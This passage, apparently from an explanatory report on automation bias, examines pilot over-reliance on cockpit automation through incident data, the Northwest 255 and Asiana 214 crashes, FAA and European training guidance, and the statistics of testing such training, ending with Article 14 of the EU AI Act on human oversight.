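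The figure is partly circular. An analyst has to infer reliance from a written account, and one of the main signs of it is that the crew didn't check. Incidents in which the crew did check would seldom have looked like over-reliance, so judgements of over-reliance and of failure to check were bound to overlap.

The reports also have no denominator, because pilots don't write to NASA about uneventful flights. Suppose the same kind of lapse occurs on a share *p* of all flights. A flight with a lapse is then more likely to end in one of these incidents than a flight without one by a factor of:

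(0.77 / 0.23) × (1 − p) / p

If crews lapse on 10% of flights, the factor is about 30, and lapses are very dangerous. If they lapse on half of flights, it is about 3. If they lapse on 77%, it is 1, and lapses make no difference. The reports are compatible with any of these rates.

MITRE, a research organisation, describes the reporting system as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. This encourages honesty but limits what researchers can learn. Pilots can't report omission errors that nobody ever noticed, so those errors never reach the database. And because NASA removes names, researchers can't tell whether ten reports came from ten pilots or from one. They therefore can't check whether the same people keep having these incidents, as they should if some pilots were lastingly less vigilant.

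Interruptions and distractions, as well as trust in automation, can stop pilots from checking. Key Dismukes and his colleagues at NASA reviewed accidents attributed to crew error and concluded that nearly half involved lapses of attention linked to interruptions, distractions or preoccupation with one task. They also analysed 107 incident reports, but they chose these because they involved competing tasks, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. A pilot interrupted by a radio call halfway through a check may miss the same thing as a pilot who trusts the computer, but a lecture on over-reliance would help only the second.

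A 1994 study by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents, or 84%. The study covered only accidents in which the flight crew was already known to have played a part, so the 84% figure doesn't apply to all airline accidents.

### Northwest 255 and Asiana 214

The evidence that automation bias caused the 1987 crash at Detroit is weaker than later accounts suggest, even though investigators examine a single accident far more closely than anyone can examine a short written report. The NTSB attributed the crash of Northwest Airlines flight 255 to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. It listed as a contributing factor a warning system that was silent because it had no electrical power. The view that the crew relied complacently on automation comes from the researcher Charles Billings, whom Prinzel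 cites, not from the NTSB's finding of cause.

Prinzel also writes that pilots had come to depend on automation to prepare the aircraft for take-off. On this aircraft, however, the crew set the flaps and slats themselves with a lever. The only automation they could have been relying on was the warning system, to alert them if they forgot. They may have been relying on it, but they had also dealt with a change of runway and missed a turn while taxiing, so they could instead have lost track of their preparations.

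The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 is better evidence of over-reliance. The Boeing 777 hit the ground short of the runway at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, killing three of the 307 people on board. The aircraft had been too high on its approach. While correcting this, the pilot flying unintentionally put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer controlled engine power to hold a chosen speed. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target before the crew tried to abandon the landing.

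The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably failed to monitor their speed because of expectancy, a heavier workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. In its finding of cause, it also criticised Boeing's documents and Asiana's courses for not adequately explaining the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot, and found that the pilot flying had received too little training in visual approaches. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, later named the flight as one of three examples of poor monitoring, along with Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447, both of which crashed in 2009.

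The training that would have helped most at San Francisco was in how the autothrottle behaved, which is not quite what Skitka proposed. General advice that automation can fail might have prompted the crew to check their speed more often. But the autothrottle was working as designed, and the pilot flying didn't know that it would stop protecting the speed in that mode. The pilots who looked at the mode display and didn't recognise that the mode was wrong also needed to know how the system behaved.

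Neither accident shows that any of the pilots was consistently poor at staying vigilant. Investigators had no earlier vigilance scores for them and no way to obtain comparable scores for the many pilots who had flown the same aircraft safely. At San Francisco, the pilot flying and the instructor beside him both failed to correct the falling speed in time. Their shared mistake suggests that many pilots would have done the same in that situation, although the airline could also have hired two poor monitors. The NTSB also cited fatigue, which would have worn off after a night's sleep.

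### The 2016 audit

Accidents like these led two members of Congress to ask whether US airlines were teaching pilots to monitor automation. The US Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, responded with an audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The auditors chose nine of 81 airlines at random and examined 19 of their plans for initial simulator training. Only five specifically mentioned pilot monitoring.

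Instructors may have taught monitoring even if the plan doesn't mention it. Eight of the nine airlines covered it through crew resource management, the courses in which pilots learn to communicate, lead and share work. But the auditors cited an industry study which found that such courses gave little guidance on managing attention during several tasks at once. After the Colgan crash, the NTSB had also found that the airline's course didn't teach active monitoring.

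FAA inspectors told the auditors that they didn't know how to judge a pilot's monitoring except by listening for callouts, in which pilots say aloud what they have done or noticed. A pilot can make a callout from habit without taking in the display, much as the Berlin students opened readings without noticing what the readings showed. The auditors mentioned better methods, such as checking whether a pilot notices a changed autopilot setting or a departure from the flight path.

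The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA define metrics for training and evaluating pilots in monitoring. The FAA agreed only in part, promising guidance on a monitoring pilot's duties by the end of January 2017 but refusing to base training on metrics. The Inspector General replied that this did not meet the full intent of the recommendation, and left it unresolved when the audit came out. The disagreement matters because, in the industry study's view, pilots concentrate on the skills they will be tested on.

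The FAA issued the promised guidance in January 2017. As Mumaw and colleagues quote it, the monitoring pilot has to follow the aircraft's current and projected path and energy, call out deviations, and intervene if necessary. This gives instructors a list of duties but no standard for how well a pilot must perform them.

### What the FAA now recommends

The FAA covers this training most fully in its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022). An FAA web record from January 2026 still listed the original version, issued on November 21, 2022, as active. Federal rules already require US airlines to train pilots in monitoring and in managing automation. The circular describes an acceptable way to do so, but airlines don't have to follow it. It includes all three kinds of training that could count as "pointing out potential errors".

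| Kind of training | What the FAA recommends |
|---|---|
| Warning | Teach common monitoring errors, the conditions that cause them, and common mistakes in using automated systems |
| Verification | Teach pilots how and when to check whether the automation's inputs and outputs are reasonable |
| Failure exposure | Practise complete and partial failures, including failed sensors and problems for which there is no checklist |

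The FAA's reason for teaching verification is close to Skitka's. It says these systems are "correct in most cases, but sometimes wrong". It suggests giving pilots rules of thumb so that they know roughly what answer to expect. One common rule allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent. A pilot who has to descend 30,000 feet should start about 90 nautical miles out, and if the flight computer gives 50, something is probably wrong.

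Such a check takes seconds and doesn't require the pilot to decide whether the computer is trustworthy in general. Pilots do it at set moments, such as before departure, descent and approach, so it doesn't depend on an alert. But it catches only gross errors. If the computer showed 85 miles when the right answer was 95, the rule wouldn't expose the error. The check also wouldn't reveal a fault that develops between the set moments.

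The circular also covers what to do after a check finds a problem. A pilot who has time, as at the gate, can compare several sources; otherwise, the FAA suggests a simpler and more conservative choice. This advice is useful for a pilot who doubts an engine-fire message, since most of the experiments measured only whether people noticed or rejected an error, not what they did next.

A 2013 US rule, which took full effect in 2019, requires airline pilots to practise recognising and handling a loss of reliable airspeed. The FAA also recommends unexpected exercises, because pilots know the standard ones so well that their performance may not reflect their underlying skill. It acknowledges that pilots cannot rehearse every malfunction. This limits the value of the training if, as the Berlin experiments suggest, experiencing one kind of failure gives little protection against another.

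Parts of the circular still rely on telling pilots to pay attention. The FAA wants airline policies to "emphasize the importance of vigilance to the flightpath". Yet the report by Mumaw and colleagues, which is on the circular's reading list, concludes that urging pilots to remain vigilant will not work. The FAA also recommends practical steps, such as planning work around the moments when a deviation is most likely or most dangerous, and rechecking the autopilot's mode after any distraction.

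It also recommends that airlines remove distractions they have created themselves. One airline required a pilot to make a passenger announcement on passing 10,000 feet, just when new altitude clearances and radio-frequency changes were likely. The airline realised that this took one pilot's attention away from the flight and dropped the rule, which helped without requiring any pilot to become more vigilant.

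The FAA and its auditors disagreed on the question addressed in the circular's chapter on monitoring. The chapter directs instructors to assess pilots' monitoring but sets no passing score or standard. An airline can therefore follow the guidance without finding out whether its pilots would notice a missing alert.

### European and international rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's list of topics for crew resource management courses includes monitoring and intervention, fatigue and vigilance, and the philosophy of using automation. Following the list is one accepted way to comply with the law, but an airline may propose another. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for national regulators, requires airlines to train crews in human performance and its limitations, but leaves each country to decide how much to include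 about automation.

Both bodies also support evidence-based training, which airlines can adopt in place of part of the traditional programme. Instructors grade pilots in varied scenarios on a set of competencies, including managing the flight path through automation. This partly provides the measurement that the US auditors wanted, but a pilot who earns a good grade for using automation might still fail to notice when it is wrong.

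The United States has tried to interest other countries in its approach by describing the draft circular to ICAO's 2022 assembly in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*. The paper was for information and discussion, and it did not make the American guidance an international requirement.

### Whether the training reduces errors in service

Researchers often judge a course by Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels: whether trainees liked it, whether they learned the material, whether they behaved differently, and whether results at work improved. The field study *Effects of Online Training on Aircrew Monitoring Behaviors* found gains at the first three levels, but its evidence about behaviour came from a simulator. As of late 2026, no published study seems to have shown that such training reduces automation errors on ordinary airline flights.

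Experienced people in the industry have doubted that earlier efforts achieved much. In a 2013 presentation, Robert Sumwalt, then a member of the NTSB, said that whatever had been done hadn't had widespread effects on monitoring. This was an expert's opinion, not a measurement, and it predates most of the current guidance, but no later measurement contradicts it.

Accident records are a poor test of training against automation bias, mostly because the events are so rare. Suppose automation errors lead to a recordable event on one flight in 10,000, and a course prevents a fifth of these events. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, an airline would need to compare about 3.5 million flights by crews who had taken the course with as many by crews who hadn't. Fatal accidents are far rarer, so an airline could never use them to tell whether such a course works.

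Common events are much more practical to study. If the event occurred on one flight in 1,000, the same comparison would need about 350,000 flights on each side, which a large airline could manage in a year or two. Many airlines already analyse flight recorder data, and some place trained observers in the cockpit. An airline that introduced a course gradually could choose at random which pilots took it first, then compare them with those who had not yet taken it.

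Flight data can show that an aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude, but not whether the pilots failed to look, misread the display or trusted the autopilot. Cockpit observers could fill in some of this, though pilots probably monitor more carefully when they are being watched. The FAA asks airlines to check their policies against both recorded data and cockpit observations. But without a comparison group, an airline can't separate the effect of a training course from that of new equipment, easier routes or better weather.

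### Awareness as a legal duty in the EU

Lawmakers outside aviation have also adopted a version of the first remedy. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware that they may over-rely on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft equipment, which has its own safety law. The Act cites no experiment showing that awareness reduces errors, and the closest evidence is mixed, since Skitka's fullest briefing reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A provider could meet the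 wording with a paragraph in a manual, which is less than Skitka's students received. The article also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it, which would help those aware of the bias to act on it.
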